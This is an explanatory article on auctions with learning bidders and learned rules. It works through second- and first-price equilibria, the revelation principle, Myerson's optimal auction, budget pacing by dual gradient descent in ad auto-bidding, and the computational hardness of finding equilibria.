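# Mechanism design with learning agents: auctions in which the bidders, the rules or both are learned

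## Auctions, bidders and learning algorithms: the basic ideas

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' bids or reports into an allocation (who gets what) and payments. *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) traces the formal framework to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who developed it during the debates of the 1960s and 1970s over central planning and markets. Auctions are the most familiar mechanisms and the subject of most of the theory.

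Auction theorists have mostly studied a single sale of a single item, with bidders who know what the item is worth to them and bid optimally. Internet platforms now run billions of auctions a day (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020, *Learning in repeated auctions*), and large bidders face the same seller repeatedly. Software places many of these bids and adjusts them based on earlier results. Researchers have also begun to train the auction rules themselves as neural networks. Mechanism design with learning agents is the study of markets in which machine learning produces the bidders, the rules or both.

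Online advertising is by far the largest use. When someone opens a web page or types a search, the platform auctions the advertising space on it. Advertisers seldom bid in these auctions by hand. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes auto-bidding as the prevalent way to manage campaigns. An auto-bidder is software that turns an advertiser's goal, budget and target return into a bid for each auction. According to Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, the oldest such product is designed to maximize clicks within a daily budget, and a later one to maximize sales or sign-ups at an average cost no higher than a stated target. According to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), advertisers like this arrangement because firms usually fix a budget first and then look for the most reach it can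 buy, and because they can check afterwards whether the software met its target.

Electricity markets are another application. *Learning to Bid in FCR Markets* (2026) studies a power producer that sells frequency containment reserve, the capacity that keeps a grid's frequency steady, in repeated auctions and learns from them how its rivals bid. Engineers have proposed similar arrangements for computing capacity and for bandwidth in communication networks, but the large-scale use of learned bidding is in advertising.

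### Two ways to sell one item

Suppose a seller has one item and two bidders want it. A bidder's value is the most it would pay for the item. Bidder A's value is 1 and bidder B's is 0.5. The winner's surplus is its value minus its payment, and a bidder who loses and pays nothing has a surplus of zero.

The two most important formats both give the item to the highest bidder and differ only in the price. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the highest losing bid. If A values the item at 1 and bids 1, and B bids 0.5, A wins under either rule. A's surplus is 0.5 under the second-price rule, where it pays 0.5, and zero under the first-price rule, where it pays 1. Welfare, the total value the allocation creates, is 1 in both cases, and the payment determines how A and the seller split it.

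In the second-price auction, A has no reason to bid anything but 1. The economist William Vickrey proved this in 1961, and Nedelec and colleagues reproduce the two-step argument. Let v be a bidder's value and r the highest rival bid.

- If the bidder bids more than v, the result changes only when r lies between v and the bid. The bidder now wins, pays r, and loses money because r exceeds v. B, for instance, could beat A by bidding 1.2, but would pay 1 for something worth 0.5.
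- If the bidder bids less than v, the result changes only when r lies between the bid and v. The bidder now loses an item it could have had at a profit. If A bids 0.4, it gives up a surplus of 0.5.

Any other change to A's bid leaves the winner and the price the same. If A bid 0.7 instead of 1, A would still win and pay 0.5, because A's bid affects only whether A wins, and B's bid sets the price A pays.

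A mechanism is truthful if reporting the true value is a bidder's best choice whatever the others do. (Such mechanisms are also called "strategy-proof" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".) Parkes and colleagues stress the practical benefit that a bidder need not reason about its rivals. This guarantee assumes that the bidder wants to maximize surplus and cares only about this auction. An auto-bidder that maximizes clicks under a budget violates the first assumption, and a bidder who will return tomorrow may violate the second.

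### Why bidders shade in a first-price auction

A sensible bidder in a first-price auction bids less than its full value, since winning with a full-value bid would earn it nothing. How much less depends on what the other bidders are likely to do, so the analysis needs the idea of an equilibrium. A bidding strategy is a rule that gives a bid for every value the bidder might have, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each bidder, in which no bidder gains by changing its own strategy alone.

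The standard example has two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each knows its own value but not the other's. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. If the rival does so, a bid of b wins when the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. The expected surplus of a bidder with value v is therefore (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. A bidder with value 0.5 earns 0.125 on average by bidding 0.25. It would earn only 0.08 by bidding 0.1, because it would win too rarely, or by bidding 0.4, because it would pay too much when it won.

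Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, derive the equilibrium bids in a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Let s(v) be the unknown bidding rule, increasing in v and the same for both bidders. A bidder with value v can act as though its value were z and bid s(z). It then wins with probability z, so its expected surplus is (v − s(z)) × z. At an equilibrium the bidder can't gain by acting as though its value were different, so this expression must peak at z = v. Setting its derivative to zero there gives v = d/dv [v × s(v)]. Integrating, with s(0) = 0, gives v × s(v) = v²/2, hence s(v) = v/2. With n bidders, the same reasoning gives bids of (n − 1)/n times the value, so bids get closer to values as the number of bidders grows. With ten bidders, each bids 90% of its value.

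In the running example, A would bid 0.5 and B 0.25, and A would pay 0.5, the same as in the second-price auction. The prices match only because of the two values chosen. If the values were 0.8 and 0.6, the seller would earn 0.4 from the first-price auction and 0.6 from the second-price one. Averaged over all pairs of values, however, the seller earns one third in both formats.

An equilibrium strategy is weaker advice than a truthful report because the best bid depends on what rivals do. Bidding half is best against a rival who bids half, but against a rival who always bids 0.3, A should bid just over 0.3. Nedelec and colleagues show that the best first-price bid b solves b + G(b)/g(b) = v, where G(b) is the probability that the highest rival bid falls below b and g is the density of that bid. (In the example, G(b) = 2b and g = 2, so b = v/2.) A bidder rarely knows G, and has to estimate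 it from past auctions or find good bids by trial. This has become pressing for advertisers because Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, according to Aggarwal and colleagues, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020.

### Bidding as a sequence of decisions

When a bidder takes part in many auctions, the money it spends and the items it wins now affect what it should do later. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that maps the bidder's state to a bid. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted slightly.

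For example, a firm needs one machine, worth 1 to it, and has no use for a second. It can bid in two successive second-price auctions, each selling one machine, and in each the highest rival bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The state is the round and whether the firm already owns a machine, the action is the bid, and the reward is the surplus in that round. If the firm reaches the second round without a machine, it should bid 1, which earns 0.5 on average. Winning the first round at price r earns 1 − r but gives up that expected 0.5, so the firm gains from winning only if r is below 0.5 and should bid 0.5. This policy earns 0.625 on average, while bidding 1 in the first round earns 0.5, even though each auction is truthful on its own.

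Real campaigns are far larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system at Meta that models each advertising campaign as an MDP. The full state at each minute covers the campaign, the auctions it can enter and the campaigns competing in them, but the software observes only a few facts about its own campaign, such as the share of the budget it has spent. The action is the bid, a single number. The reward is the total value of the auctions won in that minute. The transitions depend on the auction rules and on how every rival bids. Nobody can write down these transition probabilities, so engineers use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a policy from observed states, actions and rewards.

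### Two meanings of "regret"

Two different quantities go by the name of regret in this field, and authors usually shorten both to the one word.

A learner's hindsight regret is how much more it would have earned over many rounds by always using the best single bid or bidding rule. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round, as the difference between the total payoff of the best fixed action and the learner's total payoff, divided by the number of rounds. Suppose A, with value 1, plays four first-price auctions in which the rival bids 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and ties go to A. A bids 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, and earns 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.8. Bidding 0.5 throughout would have earned 2, so A's hindsight regret is 0.2 in total, or 0.05 per round. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average hindsight regret per round goes to zero as the number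 of rounds grows. Hartline regards this as a lower bound on rationality, because a bidder who always chose the best response would satisfy it too.

A stricter version, swap regret, is how much more the learner could have gained by replacing each bid with another every time it used it. In the same four rounds, A could have replaced every bid of 0.8 with 0.5 and kept its bids of 0.3, for a total of 2.4. Its swap regret is 0.6, three times its hindsight regret.

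Both calculations hold the rival's bids fixed. Hartline's classical model is also stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. The firm that needs one machine does not fit that model.

Misreport regret concerns an auction's rules. It is the most a bidder could gain by lying once about its value, with everyone else's reports unchanged. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) calls it "ex post regret" and computes it as the highest surplus that any false report would bring, minus the surplus from the true one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula. In a truthful mechanism, misreport regret is zero for every bidder and every value. In the running example, when both bidders report honestly, A's misreport regret under the first-price rule is 0.5, since A could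 have reported just above 0.5 instead of 1. B's is zero, because no report would let B win at a profit. Under the second-price rule, both are zero.

Confusing hindsight regret with misreport regret leads to false conclusions in either direction. A bidder may have no hindsight regret in an auction with large misreport regret. This happens in a first-price auction if A has learned to bid 0.5 against a rival who always bids 0.5. A badly programmed bidder can also accumulate hindsight regret in a truthful auction. If A keeps bidding 0.4 against that rival under the second-price rule, it forgoes 0.5 in every round.

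### How preferences shift

The textbook bidder has one value and keeps it. Values in repeated markets move, and it matters a good deal what moves them.

A bidder's own wins sometimes change how much it values later items. The simplest example is the firm with its one machine, which *DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce a simulator built for such cases. In advertising, the change is more gradual. Showing a person the same banner several times in a short period usually brings less with each repetition, so the value of the next showing depends on how many came before and how recently. A win can also change a bidder's value by giving it information. Parkes and colleagues imagine hockey fans who are unsure how much they enjoy the sport and learn a little more at each game. Such a fan may do well to pay more for a ticket than it currently seems worth.

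Values also change for reasons unrelated to the bidder's actions, such as a rise in demand before a holiday or a competitor's price cut. Patard and colleagues model these events as a separate random process that affects the reward from a win but does not depend on the bids.

Finally, the owner of the software may change its goals. In the help page *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, Google tells advertisers they can change their cost and return targets as often and by as much as they like, and promises that bids will react at once. Adjusting to a change in the bidding strategy itself takes longer. According to Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it*, this can take up to about 50 conversions (sales, sign-ups or whatever the advertiser counts) or three conversion cycles (a cycle is the time from a click to its conversion).

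In an MDP, past wins are part of the state that the bidder's actions control, and a good policy plans around them. Outside events are part of the state that changes regardless of the bidder's actions, so the bidder can forecast them but gains nothing by trying to influence them. A new goal changes the reward function, and a policy trained on the old one may still pursue the old goal well.

### Four views

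Researchers disagree about how to build markets for bidders that learn. Some keep the classical assumption that bidders, or the software acting for them, bid optimally, and choose the auction rules accordingly. Others take the auction as given and train a bidding policy by reinforcement learning. A third group makes the weaker assumption that bidders avoid hindsight regret, and looks for guarantees that hold for any such bidder. A fourth group learns the rules by training a neural network to map bids to allocations and payments so that revenue is high and misreport regret is close to zero.

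## The case for assuming that bidders bid optimally

Economists who assume optimal bidding argue that a designer can often choose rules under which the best bid is the bidder's true value, so bidders don't need to be good at calculation. Where such rules are not enough, as when one budget has to cover thousands of auctions, the best bid often follows from a short formula, and software can learn the one number in it that the bidder does not know.

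### The revelation principle

Suppose an auction has complicated rules, such as several rounds or an entry fee. By the revelation principle, a simpler mechanism can produce any outcome that this auction produces in equilibrium. The simpler mechanism asks each bidder for its value, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Several economists, including Roger Myerson, established the principle in the 1970s, and the proof is short.

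Let s(v) be what a bidder with value v does over all rounds of the complicated auction in equilibrium. The rule s may differ from bidder to bidder. The designer builds a new mechanism that asks for values, works out s for each reported value, and runs the original auction on the resulting bids. If everyone reports honestly, the allocation and payments are the same as before. If a bidder with value v could gain by reporting w instead, it could also have gained in the original auction by bidding s(w) instead of s(v) while its rivals bid as before. That is impossible because s is an equilibrium strategy, so honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism.

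In the two-bidder first-price auction where each bidder bids half its value, the corresponding mechanism gives the item to the bidder who reports the higher value and charges it half of that report, so bidders no longer need to shade their reports.

Honesty is best in this mechanism only if the rival is honest too. A mechanism is truthful in the full sense if honesty is best whatever the others do. The same proof gives this stronger result if the strategies in the original auction were also best whatever the others did.

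The principle greatly shortens the designer's search. The designer can compare only mechanisms in which honesty is optimal, rather than every conceivable set of rules with a separate guess about how people would play each one. Parkes and colleagues see this as a reversal of the usual task in artificial intelligence, because a mechanism designer can make the agents' problem easy instead of building agents that can cope with hard problems.

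### Myerson's optimal auction

In 1981 Myerson used this method to find the auction that earns a seller the most from a single item. He assumed that the bidders' values are independent draws from distributions the seller knows, and that each bidder knows its own value and maximizes its expected surplus. The revelation principle let him consider only mechanisms in which bidders report their values honestly. In any such mechanism, a bidder's chance of winning cannot fall as its value rises, and the rule for who wins determines the payments, apart from a fixed amount per bidder. Myerson therefore only had to work out who should win.

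Myerson's answer uses the virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that the bidder's value is at most v and f is the density of that value. If a seller posts one price to a crowd of buyers, lowering it slightly to v brings in the buyers whose value is about v but also gives a discount to everyone who would have paid more. The virtual value is the net gain in revenue per extra buyer, and it is negative when the discount costs more than the new sales bring in.

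Myerson proved that the seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, provided that a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no surplus. The best rule is therefore to give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and to keep it if every virtual value is negative. The winner pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won. (This version requires the virtual value to rise with the value; Myerson also solved the case where it does not.)

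For values uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is positive above 0.5. The optimal auction is thus a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5, below which the seller will not sell. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, the seller collects 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would get without a reserve. With values of 0.4 and 0.3, it keeps the item and forgoes 0.3. Averaged over all pairs of values, the reserve raises revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, a gain of 25%.

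No other auction earns more from optimal bidders under these conditions, however many rounds or fees it has. A designer who did not know how bidders would respond could not make such a claim about untried rules. But the result requires the seller to know the distribution of bidders' values, which it has to estimate.

### The best bid under a budget

Bidding one's value is the best policy in a single second-price auction, but few advertisers take part in just one. A budget links all the auctions in a campaign, because money spent in the morning is not available in the afternoon. Software agents that handle this problem are now "near-universally adopted across all mature advertising platforms", according to the December 2025 version of *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022). More than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, according to the company's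 undated page *Deliver better results with automated bidding*. Wide use does not show that the software can bid optimally. That claim rests on the following argument.

Suppose a bidder faces a series of second-price auctions. Auction j has value v_j to the bidder, and p_j is the highest rival bid, which is the price if the bidder wins. Let x_j be 1 if the bidder buys in auction j and 0 if it does not. A bidder who knew every price in advance, and had a budget B, would choose the purchases that

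- maximize the sum of (v_j − p_j) × x_j
- while keeping the sum of p_j × x_j at or below B.

If x_j can also take values between 0 and 1, this is a linear program. Aggarwal and colleagues note that its solutions are mostly whole numbers when there are many auctions, so allowing fractions makes little difference.

Now take any number a that is zero or more. A plan that respects the budget has some money left over, or none, so adding a × (B − spending) to its surplus cannot lower the total. The surplus of any affordable plan is therefore at most

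a × B + the sum of (v_j − (1 + a) × p_j) × x_j.

This expression is largest when the bidder buys exactly where v_j exceeds (1 + a) × p_j, that is, where the price is below v_j/(1 + a). In a second-price auction, a bid of v_j/(1 + a) wins exactly those auctions, and the bidder can make it without knowing the prices. If these wins use up the budget exactly, the added term is zero, so the plan reaches the upper limit and no other plan can do better. If the budget is large enough to buy everything worth having, a is zero and the bidder bids its full value.

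Aggarwal and colleagues derive the same bid from the dual of the linear program, a companion problem with one variable for each constraint. The variable for the budget constraint is a, the surplus that one more unit of money would bring. The method is called pacing because the bidder scales all its bids by the same factor.

Suppose a bidder with a budget of 10 enters four auctions in order, with values of 8, 10, 6 and 4 and prices of 6, 5, 3 and 2. The table compares bidding full value until the money runs out with bidding at a = 0.5.

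| Auction | Value | Price | Bidding full value | Bidding value/1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | wins, surplus 2 | bids 5.33, loses |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | has 4 left, loses | bids 6.67, wins, surplus 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | wins, surplus 3 | bids 4, wins, surplus 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | has 1 left, loses | bids 2.67, wins, surplus 2 |
| Total surplus | | | 5 | 10 |

The paced bids spend exactly 10 and win three auctions that each return one unit of surplus per unit of money, for a total surplus of 10. The upper limit at a = 0.5 is also 10 (5 for the budget term, plus 2.5, 1.5 and 1 for the three auctions won), so this is the best possible result. The first auction returns only a third of a unit of surplus per unit of money, so with any a between one third and one, the bidder skips it and wins the other three.

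### Cost and return targets

Many advertisers do not maximize surplus. According to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, it is often impossible to put an exact monetary value on a click. An advertiser can instead ask for as many sales as possible within a budget and at an average cost of no more than t per sale. The limit on average cost is called a return-on-spend constraint because it sets the minimum that each dollar must bring in on average.

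The derivation is the same, with a second price, c, for the second constraint. If v is the expected number of sales from an ad, Aggarwal and colleagues give the best bid as

v × (1 + t × c)/(a + c).

With no binding budget, a is zero and the bid becomes v × (t + 1/c), which is more than the target. The bid can exceed the target because the target is an average. Suppose a firm has a target of $10 per sale and can buy two ads, each certain to bring one sale, at $6 and $14. If it bids $10, it gets one sale. If it bids $15, it gets both, at an average cost of exactly $10.

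If only the budget binds, c is zero and the target drops out of the formula. Something similar happens in deployed systems. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* explains that some campaigns with a target and a tight budget were beating their targets, and their performance could fluctuate when advertisers adjusted the budget. Google changed how it handles such campaigns after August 17, 2026.

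In each of these cases the bidder multiplies its value by the same factor in every auction. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) credits an earlier paper by Aggarwal and others with the general result that this uniform scaling is optimal for auto-bidders in auctions that are truthful for surplus-maximizing bidders. Engineers still build on this result. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026), which proposes a machine-learning system, starts from the observation that bidding reduces to continually tuning the few parameters of the optimal formula.

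### Learning the price of the budget

The bidder does not know *a* in advance, because it depends on future values and prices. *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (Balseiro and Gur, 2019) showed that the bidder can learn *a* from its own spending. The paper's algorithm, dual gradient descent, works as follows for a budget *B* and *T* auctions.

1. Set a to zero and compute the target spend per auction, B/T.
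2. In each auction, bid v/(1 + a), or whatever remains of the budget if that is less.
3. After the auction, add to a the step size times the difference between what the bidder just paid and B/T. Keep a between zero and a fixed upper limit.
4. Stop when the money is gone.

An auction that costs more than the target raises a and lowers later bids, while a loss or a cheap win does the opposite. The rule is based on the upper limit from the linear program. The best a minimizes this limit, and the limit's slope at any a equals the budget minus what the bidder would spend at that a. Each auction gives a noisy measurement of the slope, which the algorithm uses to move a in the direction that should lower the limit.

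Suppose the four auctions in the table repeat for 250 rounds, with a total budget of 2,500 and a step size of 0.01. At first the bidder wins every auction and spends 16 a round when it should spend 10, so a rises by 0.06 a round. After six rounds a is 0.36, and the bid in the first auction falls to 5.88, just below the price of 6. The bidder then buys the right three auctions in each round until the last three rounds, when it can't buy anything because of its early overspending. It ends with a surplus of 2,475, against 2,500 for the best possible plan and 1,875 for bidding full value. Over a single round, however, the same algorithm would earn 5, no more than bidding full value, because it has no time to learn.

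Similarly, the general guarantee is that the algorithm's total hindsight regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of auctions. If a campaign is 100 times as long, the limit on its total loss is ten times as high, and the limit per auction is a tenth as high. Regret is measured against the best single factor in hindsight, which is a demanding benchmark because no other bidding rule does better in a truthful auction, as Gaitonde and colleagues point out. *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (2023) describes the square-root rate as optimal for this setting.

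The algorithm also needs no data about the bidder's competitors, only the bidder's own wins and losses, as Gur explains in Stanford GSB's *Where the Bidding Never Stops* (2019). Balseiro and Gur also show that if every bidder uses such a strategy, the bids converge, and as the numbers of auctions and competitors grow, the gain from switching to any other strategy becomes negligible. So simple software can bring a large market close to the equilibrium that economists assume. Google researchers and others have since studied what happens outside these conditions, including whether learning bidders reach the prices that theory predicts.

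*A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) lists two methods as popular in industry for individual campaigns, dual gradient descent and feedback control. A feedback controller adjusts bids to keep spending near its target, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature.

### Where the guarantee applies

The square-root guarantee depends on three conditions: the auctions are truthful, the bidder knows its value before it bids, and each auction's value and price are an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. (Value and price may be correlated within one auction.)

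**Truthful auctions.** The formula fails in a first-price auction, because a bidder with ample money has a = 0 and so would bid its full value. The best bid there is not a single factor times the value. Defenders of the formula reply that one factor is often all that a bidder can use. Gaitonde and colleagues observe that differences in value between ads come mainly from the platform's predictions of how likely a person is to click. An outside bidder who cannot see those predictions can only submit one number, which the platform multiplies by the predicted click rate. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that dual gradient descent still approaches the best single factor in first-price auctions, though with a weaker bound, of order T to the power 3/4.

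Pacing also has an equilibrium justification in first-price markets. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) describes the first-price pacing equilibrium, in which each bidder multiplies all its values by a single factor and bids below them only if its budget binds. Each bidder then gets the best set of ads its budget can buy at the resulting prices. However, bidders take those prices as given and do not consider whether bidding less would lower them. More recent algorithms are designed for the harder problem of accounting for that effect. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) extends dual gradient descent to first-price auctions in changing markets, with total payoff as the objective.

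The assumption of optimal bidding requires that bidders know their values. Aggarwal and colleagues treat the value as given when the auction starts because advertising platforms estimate values with prediction models trained on many advertisers over long periods. The value must also not depend on what the bidder has already won. This condition fails for a firm that needs only one machine, because winning one lowers the value of the next.

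*Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the platform can calculate what each ad is worth to each advertiser. The only private information left is the advertiser's budget and its required return, so the paper designs auctions in which advertisers report both truthfully. Advertisers in the model want as much value as possible, but will not accept any outcome that breaks one of their limits. An auction is truthful about budgets if a larger reported budget never brings less value, and if any advertiser who gets more by overstating its budget has to pay more than its true budget. Similar conditions apply to the required return. The advertiser therefore only has to state its limits honestly, much as a bidder in a second-price auction only has to state its value. In the paper's experiments, these auctions generally achieved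 more than 90% of the revenue and welfare of the best benchmarks that ignore truthfulness.

Values and prices in real markets aren't independent draws, because markets change during a campaign and rivals adjust their bids. If values and prices may follow any pattern, no algorithm can keep its hindsight regret small, because it must choose between spending now and saving for something better without being able to predict later auctions. Balseiro and Gur's algorithm then guarantees only a fraction of the best surplus, equal in the long run to the budget per auction divided by the highest possible value. With a budget of 2.5 per auction and values up to 10, that fraction is a quarter. Balseiro and Gur showed that no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

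Some evidence suggests that performance is much better than this in practice. Gaitonde and colleagues simulated markets based on auction and campaign data from Microsoft's Bing, with all bidders running dual gradient descent. Each bidder's rivals were therefore also learning, which violates the condition of independent draws. Hindsight regret relative to the best fixed factor still grew more slowly than T to the power 3/5, close to the square-root rate that the theory gives for a stable market.

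## The case against assuming that bidders can compute optimal bids

The revelation principle and the pacing formula assume that a bidder, or software acting for it, can find its best bid. Critics doubt this on four grounds. An equilibrium may take too long to compute. A bidder usually lacks the information that the computation needs. Working out what an item is worth can take a lot of time or money. And people often bid badly in experiments, even when the best bid is simple.

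### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

The rule that each of two bidders should bid half its value depends on both values coming from the same uniform distribution. When the distributions differ, economists have formulas for the equilibrium only in special cases, so computer scientists have asked whether an algorithm could find it. They count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

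Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when bidders hold subjective beliefs, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. In an approximate equilibrium, no bidder can gain more than a small fixed amount by changing its strategy. Beliefs are subjective when two bidders may disagree about the distribution of a third bidder's values.

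PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A PPAD problem is like a maze in which every room has at most one door in and one door out, and a visitor starts in a room with only a door out. The path never branches, and it cannot loop back because no room has a second door in, so it must end in some other room, which is the solution. The visitor can reach that room by walking, but if the room numbers have 100 binary digits, the path could run through up to 2^100 rooms, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. A fast algorithm for these auctions would also quickly find approximate equilibria in games with a finite number of players and actions where everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and it would break several assumptions used in cryptography.

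Hartline argues that if algorithms cannot find equilibria in general, people cannot either, because a person's reasoning is also a procedure that turns inputs into actions.

The result depends on subjective beliefs, and economists usually assume that all bidders agree on the distributions. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, call the earlier hardness results "relatively weak" for this reason. Later proofs drop the assumption but need another in its place:

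- Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, proved PPAD-completeness for independent values with publicly known distributions, but only under an unusual rule that favors particular bidders in two-way and three-way ties. When a random draw settles ties, their algorithm finds an equilibrium to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time.
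- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, proved it for the usual tie-breaking rule, but with correlated values, as when several oil companies survey the same field. Their result holds even if bidders can choose among only three bids.

The standard case, with independent values and different but publicly known distributions, "remains wide open", according to Chen and colleagues.

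The problem is easy when all values come from one distribution. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the first fast algorithm for this case. If only certain bids are allowed, a strategy is a list of thresholds, the values at which a bidder moves up to the next bid. The algorithm guesses the surplus of a bidder with the highest possible value and computes the thresholds from the top down. The lowest threshold shows whether the guess was too high or too low, so each attempt halves the range of possible guesses.

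### Several auctions at once

A second-price auction for one item avoids these difficulties, because no bidder has to think about its rivals. But when bidders bid in several such auctions at once, even a single bidder's best response can be extremely hard to find, as Cai and Papadimitriou showed in 2014 in *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*.

A simplified version of their construction uses the firm that needs one machine. Many machines are on sale at the same moment, each in its own second-price auction, and the firm values having one at about 1.75. Each of its rivals wants one of two sets of machines, with equal probability. A machine that some rival wants costs 1, and a machine that nobody wants is free. The firm has two sensible options:

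- Bid its full value on one machine. In the construction, any given machine has a wanting rival with probability 7/8, so the firm earns 1.75 − 0.875 = 0.875 on average.
- Bid a little under 1 on every machine. The firm then gets a free machine whenever at least one is unwanted, and earns 1.75 times the probability of that.

The second option is better if this probability exceeds one half. With 50 rivals there are 2^50 combinations of wants, about a million billion, and the firm has to know whether more than half leave a machine unwanted. Questions about whether a majority of cases meet a condition make up a class called PP. Computer scientists believe PP is much harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

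Cai and Papadimitriou's result for simultaneous auctions differs from the first-price results because a bidder cannot easily find its best bid even when it knows exactly how its rivals behave. In a single first-price auction, a bidder with that knowledge can try each possible bid and pick the best, and only the equilibrium is hard to find.

The practical loss may still be small. The firm could simulate its rivals 10,000 times and estimate the probability to within about one percentage point. If that estimate is too coarse to show which option is better, the two options earn nearly the same, and choosing the wrong one loses about 2% of the surplus. Cai and Papadimitriou also proved that approximate equilibria are NP-hard to find. But their proof applies only to a margin of error of at most 0.07% of a bidder's best achievable surplus, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that comes within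 1%.

### How close numerical solvers get

A hardness proof shows that no algorithm is likely to solve every case of a problem quickly, and one contrived family of cases is enough to prove it. Chen and colleagues, for example, build auctions that imitate a computer circuit. In these auctions, the probability that one bidder bids high has to equal the sum of the probabilities for two others. Real auctions need not look like this. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) separates the complexity of a problem from the success of learning algorithms on particular auctions.

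Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) investigated the second question in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, using neural networks trained by self-play. Martin Bichler's group at the Technical University of Munich built the method.

1. A small neural network represents each bidder's strategy. Its input is the bidder's value and its output is a bid.
2. The computer draws a large batch of values, about 260,000 in most experiments, and simulates the auctions.
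3. For each bidder, it makes 64 slightly altered copies of the network and measures how much surplus each copy earns against the others' current strategies.
4. It moves the network's parameters toward the copies that earned more, updates all bidders at once, and repeats.

The altered copies are necessary because the usual training method fails. That method adjusts a bid according to how a tiny change in it would change the surplus. In a first-price auction, a tiny change makes no difference to a losing bidder's surplus, while a winner always gains by paying slightly less. Training therefore pushes bids down, and when the researchers tried it, all the networks learned to bid zero.

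The experiments covered 21 auction settings, 18 of which have a known equilibrium. In a first-price auction with two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 10, each bidder earns 1.67 on average in equilibrium, and a bidder could gain at most about 0.001 by deviating from the learned strategies. With ten bidders and normally distributed values, the learned bids differed noticeably from the equilibrium bids, but mostly at low values, where a bidder almost never wins, so the loss in surplus was small.

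The hardest test had six bidders competing for six items, with each bidder interested in two overlapping bundles. This auction has no known equilibrium under the first-price rule, so the researchers estimated how much a bidder could gain by deviating. The estimated gain averaged less than 1% of the bidder's surplus, but at the least favorable value it was about 6% of average surplus for the smaller bidders. Training took 81 minutes on one graphics card. An earlier method needed more than 54,000 processor-core hours, though it met a stricter test of accuracy.

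*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) divides values and bids into a grid and finds equilibria of symmetric auctions in seconds, without neural networks.

These results weaken the hardness argument for small and medium-sized auctions but do not settle it for large ones. Heidekrüger and colleagues note that their approach could not handle auctions the size of real spectrum sales on the hardware of the time. They prove convergence only under a condition that is difficult to verify, and only for a kind of network that they did not use in their experiments.

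### What a real bidder does not know

The solver also has information that no bidder has, namely the distribution of every bidder's values and, during training, every bidder's current strategy. After training, a network needs only its own bidder's value, but training it requires simulating the whole market. *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Thoma, Curry and colleagues, 2023) trains only one bidder, in auctions with several rounds, but its method still needs a simulator of the auction, a publicly known distribution of values, and rivals whose strategies never change.

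Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, argue that software agents in real markets lack the information about others' costs or values that they would need to derive an equilibrium strategy. After each round, a seller on a large platform may see only its own profit, not what another price would have earned.

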